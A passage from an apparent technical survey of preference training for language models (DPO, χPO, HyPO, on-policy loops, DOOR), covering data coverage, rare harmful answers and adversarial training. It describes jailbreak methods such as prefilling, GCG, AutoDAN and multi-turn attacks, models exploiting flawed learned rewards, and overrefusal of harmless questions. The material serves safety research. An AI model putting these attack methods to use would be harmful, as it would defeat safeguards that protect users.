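Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, average the ratio instead of taking its maximum. Their coefficient for a policy is

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right].$$

A guarantee based on *single-policy concentrability* depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, the coefficient of one policy $\pi^*$ that the tuned model should match, so the data need to cover only the responses that policy produces. A guarantee based on *all-policy concentrability* depends on $\max_{\pi} C^{\pi}$, the largest coefficient of any policy the model could represent, including bad ones.

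These coefficients can differ a lot. Suppose the reference policy gives the warning with probability 0.5, the cleaner answer with 0.499 and the vinegar answer with 0.001.

| Condition | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Global coverage | 1,000 |
| Coverage within a KL ball of radius 0.1 | about 37 |
| All-policy concentrability | 1,000 |
| Single-policy concentrability, for a policy that always gives the warning | 2 |

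The amount of data a concentrability bound requires is proportional to its coefficient, so the amounts required under the two kinds of concentrability differ here by a factor of 500.

Global coverage is unrealistic for full-length responses if each response counts separately. When there are $N$ possible responses, at least one has a probability of $1/N$ or less, and some policy produces it with probability 1, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $N$. For responses of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, $N$ is about $10^{94}$, so a bound with this constant holds but is too loose to be useful.

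Keeping the policy close to the reference helps less than it seems to, because the KL divergence is an average over responses. A limit on it is most likely to fail to prevent harmful answers that are rare. For example, a policy that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, 22,000 times as often as the reference, can have a KL divergence of only 0.09. Song and colleagues point out that the probability ratio between the policy and the reference for one response can grow exponentially even when the divergence is bounded.

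### Prompts need coverage too

All of these conditions apply only to prompts with $d(x) > 0$. If no training prompt asks about cleaning products, the theorems do not constrain the model's behaviour on the bleach question, however well the dataset covers responses to other prompts.

Rare prompts are also a problem. If one prompt in 10,000 concerns mixing household chemicals, a dataset of 60,000 prompts with one pair each contains about six such pairs, or 12 responses. If the reference policy recommends vinegar in one in a thousand answers to these prompts, the chance that any of the 12 does so is only about 1%.

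The prompts that users send may also follow a different distribution, $d_{\text{use}}$. The ratio that matters is then

$$\frac{d_{\text{use}}(x)}{d(x)} \times \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

If the chemical questions make up 1% of use instead of 0.01%, the prompt part contributes a factor of 100. Multiplying this by the factor of 1,000 for the vinegar answer gives 100,000.

Changing how rejected responses are chosen does not add prompts that the dataset lacks. Testers who try to provoke bad behaviour can supply some of the missing prompts, but a dataset made entirely of their prompts has no examples of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, and the tuned model may refuse such questions.

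### Why online reinforcement learning needs less coverage

Song and colleagues compare DPO with two-stage reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward model learns from the same fixed dataset. They call the two-stage method "online" because it trains the policy and calculates the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, although it collects no new labels from annotators.

Song and colleagues first show that DPO can fail without global coverage even when its implicit rewards are almost exactly right. In policy Q, the implicit rewards of both covered answers are 2.3 too low, but this doesn't change the loss because the shift is the same for both. Song and colleagues rule out such large shifts by assuming that the implicit rewards, after normalization, are close to the true ones on average over the reference policy's responses. Their counterexample lowers each covered response's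 implicit reward by a small amount $\varepsilon$. This multiplies each covered response's probability by $e^{-\varepsilon/\beta}$, and the remaining probability goes to the uncovered response. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the uncovered response gets 9.5% at $\beta = 1$ and 63% at $\beta = 0.1$. The reference policy never produces this response, so the KL penalty is infinite and the policy's score on the original objective is minus infinity.

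With global coverage, the shortfall of DPO on that objective is at most of order

$$C_{\text{glo}}\,\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{DPO}}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{DPO}}$ is the mean squared error of its implicit rewards under the reference policy. The coefficient appears because the error is small where the data are, while the policy may write something else. If it writes a response 1,000 times as often as the reference does, the error on that response counts 1,000 times as much.

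For the online method, $C_\varepsilon$ replaces $C_{\text{glo}}$ in the bound. The argument assumes that the learned rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The trained policy must score at least as well as the reference on the learned objective. The reference pays no KL penalty, and no policy can gain more than $2R'$ in reward, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

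The trained policy therefore stays inside a ball of that radius, so the data only needs to cover responses that policies in the ball might generate. DPO has no such limit, because its implicit reward for an unseen response can be as large as the policy's probability for that response allows.

The online method's success depends on the assumption that rewards are bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this method would fail too if a reward model could give the vinegar answer an unlimited score. They defend the assumption by saying that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards during reinforcement learning.

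The ball is also very large at common settings. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, its radius is 20, large enough to include a policy that always writes a response the reference would produce once in 485 million attempts. The theorem establishes a real difference between the two methods, but it guarantees little about rare harmful answers. Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, extends DPO with a KL penalty calculated on fresh samples.

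Their negative result also covers only what the loss permits, not what training will produce. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) object in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that it is unclear whether DPO would ever return the policy in the counterexample.

### Low error and high regret

A separate reward model with a small test error doesn't remove the coverage problem. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that, for a given data distribution, a sufficiently low average error on that distribution guarantees low *regret*, which is how far the policy trained on the reward model falls short of the best one. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which the trained policy can still have high regret.

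Suppose the true rewards are 1 for the warning, 0.5 for the cleaner answer and 0 for the vinegar answer, and the reference probabilities are again 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. A learned reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the vinegar answer a reward of 2. Its average error is only 0.002, because the mistake affects one response in a thousand. A policy that maximises this learned reward always gives the vinegar answer, which has the lowest true reward of the three.

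Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when the training objective includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy. In the example, the best policy recommends vinegar in 1.1% of answers when the strength of the KL penalty is $\beta = 0.5$, but in 98% when $\beta = 0.1$. A developer who looked only at the test error could not tell whether her model would recommend vinegar rarely or almost always.

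### Generalization between responses

Preference training often improves models, even though it seems impossible for the data to cover every response individually. Training on one response also changes how a model handles others, which can substitute for covering those responses directly.

Song and colleagues illustrate this with responses described by two features: $(1, 0)$, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(0, 1)$. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the data compare only the first two responses. They print the weights as 10 and 1, which would make the unseen response, $(0, 1)$, the worst of the three. Their conclusion holds only if the weights are swapped, which gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. The comparison in the data then shows that moving half a unit from the first feature to the second adds 4.5 to the reward. The unseen response is another half unit away, so a linear model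 predicts that its reward is 4.5 higher still. Starting from equal probabilities, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ gives the unseen response 98.9%, so in this example both responses in the dataset should lose probability.

An experiment tested the idea on 100 artificial responses with 16 features each. The training data were 10,000 comparisons among only 50 of the responses, which did not include the best one. DPO and the online method both raised the probability of the best response while the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell.

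Extrapolation can also increase harm. Suppose annotators prefer a specific tip to a vague one. The model may extrapolate to an even more specific answer that gives quantities for mixing bleach and vinegar. Extrapolation is safe only if the true reward depends on the features in the way the model assumes.

Pan and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about unseen responses. They prove that if a good response never appears in the comparisons, a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves its probability unchanged. On this view, training from the reference could never produce policy Q or the helpful extrapolation above.

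The difference comes from how the proof models training. It assumes that training can adjust each response's log-ratio separately, and it does not require probabilities to sum to one. The second simplification alone makes the theorem inexact. Suppose the chosen, rejected and unseen responses start with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. A step that raises the chosen response's log-probability by 0.1 and lowers the rejected response's by the same amount leaves a total of 0.934. Rescaling the total to one raises the unseen response's probability to 0.107.

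Shared parameters matter much more, because training on some responses can change the probability of others. When Razin and colleagues trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose even though "Yes" was neither a preferred nor a rejected response. Pan and colleagues' theorem is best interpreted to mean that the loss has no term that directly rewards a response missing from the data. Song and colleagues' counterexample covers every policy that fits the data, whether or not training would reach it. Real training falls between these two cases, at a point that depends on how the model relates one response to another.

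Another experiment by Song and colleagues removed the features, so that each of 500 responses had its own independent score. The data covered half of them. DPO increased the average probability of the uncovered half, whose rewards were random and could have been arbitrarily bad. The loss alone is hard to reconcile with this result. Starting from a uniform policy, plain gradient steps raise some scores and lower others by equal amounts, which would shift probability from the uncovered responses as a group to the covered ones. Some other detail of the setup, such as the optimizer, presumably caused the increase.

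### Directions the data do not span

When responses share features, the useful question is whether the comparisons vary in every direction that matters. Zou and colleagues claim that their sample-complexity bound for HPS ensures better alignment with fewer training samples. But the dataset-dependent norm in that bound can ignore errors in some directions. A standard norm of this kind is

$$\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert_{\Sigma} = \sqrt{(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top\, \Sigma\, (\hat\theta - \theta^*)},$$

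where $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the fitted and ideal parameters. The matrix $\Sigma$ averages the products of feature differences between the compared responses. An error in a direction where the responses never differ counts as zero.

Take two features, one for tone and one for chemical safety, with ideal weights of 1 and 5. If every rejected response is a near miss that differs from the chosen one only in tone, then

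$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A fitted model with weights of 1 and −5 has zero error in this norm, although it prefers dangerous chemistry to safe chemistry. Adding a few pairs that differ in safety might raise the lower-right entry to 0.0001. The model's error would then be 0.1, which still looks small. Detecting the mistake reliably requires many more such pairs.

HPS with a positive $\gamma$ is particularly prone to this problem because a good reward model leads it to put less weight on dangerous rejected responses. Off-topic rejected responses also fail to cover the safety direction, because they differ from the chosen response mainly in subject. A pool of harmful responses written in the same tone as the safe ones would cover that direction well.

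Adversarial selection can therefore improve coverage as well as damage it. In the earlier example, the vinegar answer had a probability of 0.001 under the reference. If a developer raises that answer's share of the responses in the data to 0.4, the coefficient for a policy that always recommends vinegar drops from 1,000 to 2.5. Coverage improves only for the kinds of harmful answer that the search found.

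### A stronger penalty for leaving the data

If complete coverage is out of reach, a training method can instead avoid responses about which the data reveal little. Researchers call this *pessimism*. Huang and colleagues build it into chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), which changes one part of the DPO loss. With $z$ for the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, DPO uses $\log z$ in the implicit reward, while χPO uses

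$$\phi(z) = z + \log z.$$

The extra $z$ corresponds to a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows in proportion to $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$. This expectation is the single-policy coefficient $C^\pi$, so the penalty is large exactly when the policy relies on responses that the data cover poorly. The KL penalty averages only the logarithm of the ratio. When rewards have a range of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about 22,000, while the limit under the χPO penalty is on the order of 11.

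The new formula doesn't rule out policy Q by itself, since the vinegar answer still appears in no pair. The proof also requires the differences between implicit rewards to stay below some limit for all responses. Suppose the limit is 20, $\beta = 1$, and the reference recommends vinegar once in a thousand answers. Policy Q raises that answer's probability 900-fold. Under DPO, this gives the answer an implicit reward of 6.8, about 11 above the lowest of the three, so the policy is within the limit. Under χPO, the answer's implicit reward is 907, so the policy exceeds the limit, and no policy within it can recommend vinegar in more than about 1.8% of answers. Huang and colleagues clip the differences during training, but clipping acts only on pairs in the dataset, so the limit remains an assumption about the model for unseen responses.

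Given this assumption, enough capacity to represent the best policy, and preferences that follow Bradley-Terry, they prove with high probability that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward, $\hat\pi$ is the tuned policy, $R$ is the largest possible reward, $V$ is the limit on implicit reward differences, $n$ is the number of pairs, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The bound requires a $\beta$ suited to the comparison policy $\pi^*$. The developer can choose any $\pi^*$, and bad policies that the data cover poorly no longer affect the result. Setting $\pi^*$ to the reference policy gives a coefficient of 1, so χPO should never do much worse than the model it started from.

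Huang and colleagues construct an example in which DPO does much worse than χPO. The reference policy gives a reliable answer half the time and a useless answer almost all the rest. It also has two very rare answers, one excellent and one bad, and the model class contains two reward functions that disagree about which is which. With 1,000 pairs and a probability of 1 in 2,000 for each rare answer, there is a 13.5% chance that neither appears in the data. The data then can't show which reward function is right, and the method may pick the wrong one. If it does, their formulas imply that at $\beta = 0.05$ the policy gives the bad answer 96% of the time under DPO and 0.5% under χPO. Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 lowers the DPO rate to about 1%, but the policy then gives the useless answer 7.5% of the time. They prove that neither tuning $\beta$ nor adding a supervised fine-tuning term solves the problem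 for DPO in general. That term did prevent the drop in refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiments, so a remedy without a worst-case guarantee can still be useful.

The χPO guarantee has two limits for safety. If the safest answer never appears in the data, its coverage coefficient is huge, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that χPO will find it. The theorem also concerns only average reward. If a harmful answer scores 1 point below a safe one, a policy that gives the harmful answer once in 100 attempts has a shortfall of only 0.01.

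### When coverage is not enough

Song and colleagues' positive result for DPO assumes that its implicit rewards can match the true ones. Gopalan and colleagues show what happens when the model lacks the capacity for this. They prove that DPO minimises

$$\sum_{x,\,a,\,b} n_{x,a,b}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{x,a,b}\,\|\,p^{\theta}_{x,a,b}\big),$$

where $n_{x,a,b}$ is the number of comparisons between $a$ and $b$, $p^*$ is the true chance that annotators prefer $a$, and $p^\theta$ is the chance implied by the policy. The counts matter only when no policy can match every true preference, and the model then fits the frequent comparisons at the expense of the rare ones.

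Their example has three responses and a model with a single parameter $\theta$. For the bleach question, the model gives the cleaner, warning and vinegar answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can make the cleaner answer more likely only by making the warning less likely. The true rewards are 3 for the warning, 2 for the cleaner and 1 for the vinegar. The reference gives each answer probability 1/3, so global coverage holds with $C_{\text{glo}} = 3$. The table shows the exact optimum at $\beta = 1$ when the dataset contains unlimited comparisons of only one kind.

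| Responses compared | Warning | Cleaner | Vinegar | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| Cleaner and vinegar | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 1.85 |
| Warning and cleaner | 0.506 | 0.186 | 0.307 | 2.20 |
| Warning and vinegar | 0.867 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 2.75 |

Training on comparisons between cleaner and vinegar answers teaches the model to prefer the cleaner answer, as the annotators do. But the model also gives the best answer much less often, and its average reward falls below where it started. Gopalan and colleagues find the same failure when the data include all three kinds of comparison but those between cleaner and vinegar answers greatly outnumber the rest. Neither noise nor a small sample can be the cause, because the labels are correct on average and the data are unlimited. Two-stage reinforcement learning with an accurate reward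 model would have increased the average reward, because it optimises that average directly.

This result makes the choice of rejected responses more important, since any selection rule changes the counts. The general analysis relies on an approximation that holds for large $\beta$, and a language model with billions of parameters is far more flexible than one with a single parameter. The example shows that global coverage can't guarantee success, but not how often real models fail this way.

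Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to each response's implicit reward so that the loss can fit preferences the policy cannot represent. Training on UltraFeedback improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 32% with AuxDPO and 14% with DPO. RewardBench 2 again tests how well the model ranks responses, not whether it gives safe answers.

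### Assumptions, failures and signs

No measurement can confirm global coverage for a language model, but several of the failures leave signs that a developer can check.

| Assumption | How selection breaks it | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| The pairs cover the responses that the tuned policy may write | A few random samples per prompt miss rare harmful answers; an adversarial search that rewrites the chosen response stays close to its wording | The tuned model's own answers resemble neither response in the pairs; chosen and rejected responses both lose probability |
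| The training prompts cover those in use | Random prompts rarely concern dangerous topics; a set of attack prompts leaves out harmless questions that resemble them | Harmful answers or wrong refusals cluster in topics that are rare in training |
| Compared responses differ in safety as well as style and topic | Random responses from other prompts differ mainly in topic; near misses may differ only in tone | Held-out margins are large on ordinary pairs but small or negative on pairs that differ only in safety |
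| Annotators' choices imply bounded rewards | A judge always rejects the harmful response that a search finds, so no finite margin is large enough | Accuracy on the training pairs reaches 100% and margins keep growing |
| The policy stays where its rewards are accurate | Random samples contain too few rare responses to correct their rewards; an adversarial search corrects only those it finds | Some of the policy's own answers have a far higher probability than under the reference, even if the average KL divergence is small |
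| The model can represent the true preferences | Both random and adversarial selection change how often each comparison occurs | Training again with different weights on the same pairs reverses some of the model's preferences |

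## Fresh sampling and adversarial search for rare harmful responses

A developer who can't cover every response in advance can collect new preference pairs as the model changes. Fresh samples show what the model currently writes, but they rarely include answers it gives once in a million attempts, so she has to search for those.

### The on-policy loop

Each round of on-policy preference training has three steps:

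1. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt.
2. An annotator or a reward model labels the better one as chosen.
3. The developer updates the policy with the DPO loss on the new pairs and returns to step 1.

In this loop, unlike the setup that Pan and colleagues analysed, a good answer is not rejected merely because the policy wrote it. In their setup, only the rejected responses were freshly sampled, and nobody compared them with the chosen ones.

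In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse the loop with the initial model as the reference policy in every round. They advise against using each round's policy as the next reference, because the changes compound. Suppose one response has a reward 1 higher than another and $\beta = 1$. With a fixed reference, the best policy multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by 2.7, however many rounds there are. With a new reference each round, five rounds multiply the odds by 148, and further rounds leave only the highest-reward response.

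### How each batch improves the next

The analysis describes each response by $d$ features $\phi(x,y)$ and considers policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\theta^\top \phi(x,y)}.$$

It assumes that preferences follow Bradley-Terry and that the labels reflect them exactly. Let $r$ be the distance between the current parameters and the target's, and $R$ its largest possible value at the start. $C(r)$ is the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within distance $r$ of the target. This coefficient compares how much the features vary under the target with how much they do under the sampling policy. It is 1 at the target and can grow with distance, up to $e^{2r}$.

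With high probability, a round with $n$ pairs brings the policy within a distance $r_{k+1}$ of the target, where

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{A\, C(r_k)}{n}$$

and $A$ collects the other factors. A policy closer to the target has better coverage, so the next batch is more informative. The table shows these limits for $C(r) = e^{2r}$, a starting distance of 3 and batches with $n/A = 100$. The last column applies the same formula to pairs that all come from the initial policy.

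| Rounds of data | Distance, fresh batches | Distance, initial policy only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

To reach 0.11 with samples from the initial policy, the developer would need about 315 rounds' worth of data. But if $n/A$ were only 40, the limit after the first fresh batch would be 3.18, which is no better than the starting point. The theorem therefore requires a batch size above a threshold proportional to $C(R)$. Above it, the error after $K$ rounds satisfies

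$$\lVert \hat\theta_K - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\lesssim\; \max\left\{\frac{R^2}{n},\; R^2 \eta^{2K}\right\}, \qquad 0 < \eta < 1,$$

leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the features. The error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a floor set by the batch size.

Kim and colleagues also prove that any method that learns only from $n$ pairs sampled from the initial policy has a worst-case expected error of at least order $\sqrt{C(R)/n}$, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. The on-policy loop needs about the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C(R)\log(R/\varepsilon)$. With $C(R) = 403$, $R = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and again ignoring constants, sampling from the initial policy takes 4 million pairs and the loop takes 90,000. They call this an exponential separation in overhead because a logarithm replaces $1/\varepsilon^2$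 as the multiplier of $C(R)$. The total does not shrink exponentially, since the $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ term remains.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks for rare harmful answers, because the required batch size is also proportional to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the variance of the target policy's features in the direction where they vary least. If one feature marks harmful answers and the target gives such an answer once in a million, $\lambda$ is at most about one in a million. The theorem's required batch size therefore grows as the target's harmful answers become rarer.

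Kim and colleagues propose a sampler that removes this dependence and needs only two rounds. Half of each batch comes from the policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to cover every feature direction. However, the sampler requires a separate optimization for every prompt, and the error measure in the guarantee gives little weight to directions in which the target hardly varies.

Their experiments support using fresh samples in practice. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, with UltraFeedback prompts and a reward model as the judge, on-policy DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three rounds. Three epochs of DPO on a fixed dataset reached 41.3%. In a summarization experiment, DPO on the first round's data stopped improving after one epoch and then got worse, while on-policy DPO made large gains over five rounds.

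The summarization baseline reused one batch of pairs, while the loop used a newly labelled batch each round. The loop therefore used five times as many labelled pairs, which may explain some of its advantage. A fairer baseline would use five batches sampled from the initial policy. Neither experiment measured how often the models gave harmful answers.

### Controlling divergence with unlabelled samples

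Fresh labels can be expensive. HyPO, the hybrid method from Song and colleagues, takes its comparisons from a fixed preference dataset and uses fresh samples only to limit how far the policy moves from the reference. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda_{\text{KL}}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

At each step the current policy generates new responses, which need no labels, and the penalty pushes down each response's log-probability in proportion to $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. HyPO would quickly penalise policy Q from the earlier coverage example, because the vinegar answer would appear in about 90% of the samples. If the reference gives that answer once in a thousand samples, its log-ratio is 6.8.

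When 1.4-billion-parameter models summarized Reddit posts, HyPO achieved a win rate of 46.4%, compared with 42.2% for DPO, and a KL divergence of 27.1, compared with 44.9. With 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO's win rate was 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and its divergence was 49.0, compared with 69.0. The smaller model's win rates had standard deviations of about 2.5 points across three runs, so its improvement in win rate is less clear than its reduction in divergence. Song and colleagues acknowledge that two-stage reinforcement learning still wins more comparisons, although it also needs a reward model and a value network.

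They also trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct. DPO lowered its MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate was 28.4% for DPO and 30.7% for HyPO.

As the coverage examples showed, a KL penalty still does little about rare failures, because an answer that seldom appears in the samples adds almost nothing to the average.

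### What random sampling misses

If a model gives a harmful response with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ independent samples include at least one is $1 - (1-p)^N$.

| Probability of a harmful response | Chance that 100 samples include one | Expected number in 50,000 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 500 | about 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5 | about 30,000 |
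| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.05 | about 3 million |

HPS picks from a pool of about a hundred candidates per prompt. If the model produces a harmful response once in 10,000 samples on average, about 99% of these pools won't contain one, and no selection rule can pick a response that was never sampled. At one in a million, even 50,000 samples would have about a 95% chance of containing none.

The on-policy loop runs into the same limit as the model improves. If the model starts by giving harmful answers 1% of the time and each round reduces this tenfold, successive batches of 50,000 answers contain about 500, 50, 5 and 0.5 harmful ones. By the fourth batch, there are usually few or none left to train on.

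Such rates still matter for widely used models. At a million queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million produces one harmful answer a day on average, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five safety-trained models. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

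| Model | One answer, always taking the likeliest token | 10,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one answer per request would have missed most of these failures. But the figures for 10,000 samples depend heavily on the automatic judge's accuracy. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would mark 63% of requests as dangerous even for a perfectly safe model.

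Angell and colleagues reduce the cost of finding rare failures by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, $q$, and correcting for the change:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i), \qquad y_i \sim q(\cdot \mid x),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. In the simplest case, the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time and the original gives the same answer once in 10,000 attempts. Of 500 samples, about 250 are harmful. Each gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001. The same number of samples from the original model would contain 0.05 harmful answers on average.

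Real responses vary in probability, so the weights vary too. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The method measures risk without changing the model, but a developer can also use a deliberately unsafe model to supply rejected responses.

### Searching for failures

Training against the worst known failures was common practice by 2023, according to Roger's *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (2023). He cites 2022 work by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues on adversarial training for high-stakes reliability.

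In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) used harmful responses that people had already labelled. They discarded the human-chosen responses, some of which were also toxic, and instead compared each harmful response with several of the model's own samples. They warn that training a model to make harmful responses less likely, without other responses to compare them with, can make it useless.

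The samples come from several stages of training, which probably matters. If they came only from the current policy, the updates raising their probability would cancel on average, as the updates lowering the probability of on-policy rejected responses did. Samples from earlier stages move the model back towards how it used to write.

This method lowered the harmfulness score of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 1.36 to −4.27, as measured by a reward model (lower is better). DPO reached −1.02 with the original human-labelled pairs and −2.97 with the same data as the new method, so both the data and the loss seem to have contributed. Alpaca's helpfulness score fell from −11.86 to −13.17.

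Labelled failures run out, so adversarial training also changes the prompt. Testers or programs write requests intended to elicit a harmful answer, and the developer trains the model to refuse them. A faster version alters the numerical vectors that represent the prompt's words. With $y_h$ for the harmful response and $y_s$ for the refusal, the search looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y_h \mid x + \delta) - \log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x + \delta)\Big],$$

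and training then lowers this maximum. The pair stays the same while the search makes the input as difficult as possible. Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to activations deeper inside the model. These altered vectors need not correspond to any text a person could type, so a model may learn to resist attacks that nobody could make and still fail on ordinary requests.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models may refuse a complicated attack but comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. The search explores the area around each training prompt, but the dataset contains too few kinds of prompt to cover these variations.

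Hu and colleagues' remedy uses a diffusion language model, which learns prompts and responses jointly and can therefore propose prompts that fit a given harmful response. They keep the 1,600 prompts that best expose failures and apply the vector search to each one. A KL penalty on ordinary conversations limits changes to the model's other behavior. They report substantially better resistance to attacks than with earlier methods.

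They also prove that if the loss never exceeds $M$ in size, the average worst-case loss on real prompts differs from that on generated prompts by at most $2M\varepsilon$. The term $\varepsilon$ is the average total variation distance between the two prompt distributions, which is the largest difference in probability they give to any set of prompts. A small $\varepsilon$ doesn't guarantee coverage of rare prompts, because a generator could leave out a type that makes up 1% of real prompts and still have an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01.

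### The dual-objective method

A search can also start partway through a response. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Vinegar is safe" once in 10,000 attempts, then completes the harmful answer 90% of the time. Random samples almost never show what follows this opening. If training on the opening cuts the completion rate to 5%, the overall rate of the harmful answer falls from 90 to 5 in a million, even if the opening remains as common as before.

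In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) build their method, DOOR, around such openings. They criticise DPO as a way to teach refusal because the saturation and likelihood displacement described earlier can leave a refusal unlikely even when its margin over the harmful response is large.

DOOR replaces the DPO loss with the sum of two terms:

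$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{-\log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x \oplus y_{h,<k})}_{\text{refusal training}} \;\underbrace{-\,\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\big(-\beta \log \rho_\theta(x, y_h)\big)}_{\text{unlearning}}\Big].$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the refusal, with the opening tokens of a harmful response, $y_{h,<k}$, appended to the prompt. The number of these tokens varies at random. The second term, known as negative preference optimization, lowers the probability of the harmful response relative to the reference model.

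The table compares how strongly training pushes on each log-probability at $\beta = 0.5$, assuming the refusal's probability hasn't changed. The learning rate sets the overall scale, so only the decline within each column matters.

| Fall in the harmful response's log-probability | DPO, both pushes | DOOR, refusal | DOOR, harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 1 | 0.15 |
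| 10 | 0.003 | 1 | 0.013 |

DOOR therefore keeps raising the probability of the refusal after the harmful response has become very unlikely. Fine-tuning also makes the refusal more likely relative to every other response, including those missing from the data.

A second version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that turn an answer into a refusal, such as "cannot". The weight is the ratio of the token's probability under a safer model to its probability under the reference model, raised to the power $1/\tau$. With $\tau = 5$, a token that is 32 times as likely under the safer model gets a weight of 2. A model tuned with DPO can serve as the safer model. Both versions also train on ordinary helpful answers, which receive 80% of the weight in the total loss.

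Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests so that they could obtain enough harmful responses. The copy generated the rejected responses, a safety-trained model generated the refusals, and people checked the pairs. The first four result columns below give attack success rates for Llama 3 8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the start of a harmful answer. GCG and AutoDAN add optimized text to the request, while multi-turn attacks lead up to it over a conversation. HellaSwag tests commonsense reasoning, and XSTest measures refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. All figures are percentages.

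| Method | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn | HellaSwag accuracy | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 | 57.7 | 40.9 |
| Refusal training only | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 | 56.4 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 | 56.4 | 45.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 | 56.5 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 | 57.3 | 44.0 |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 57.4 | 40.4 |

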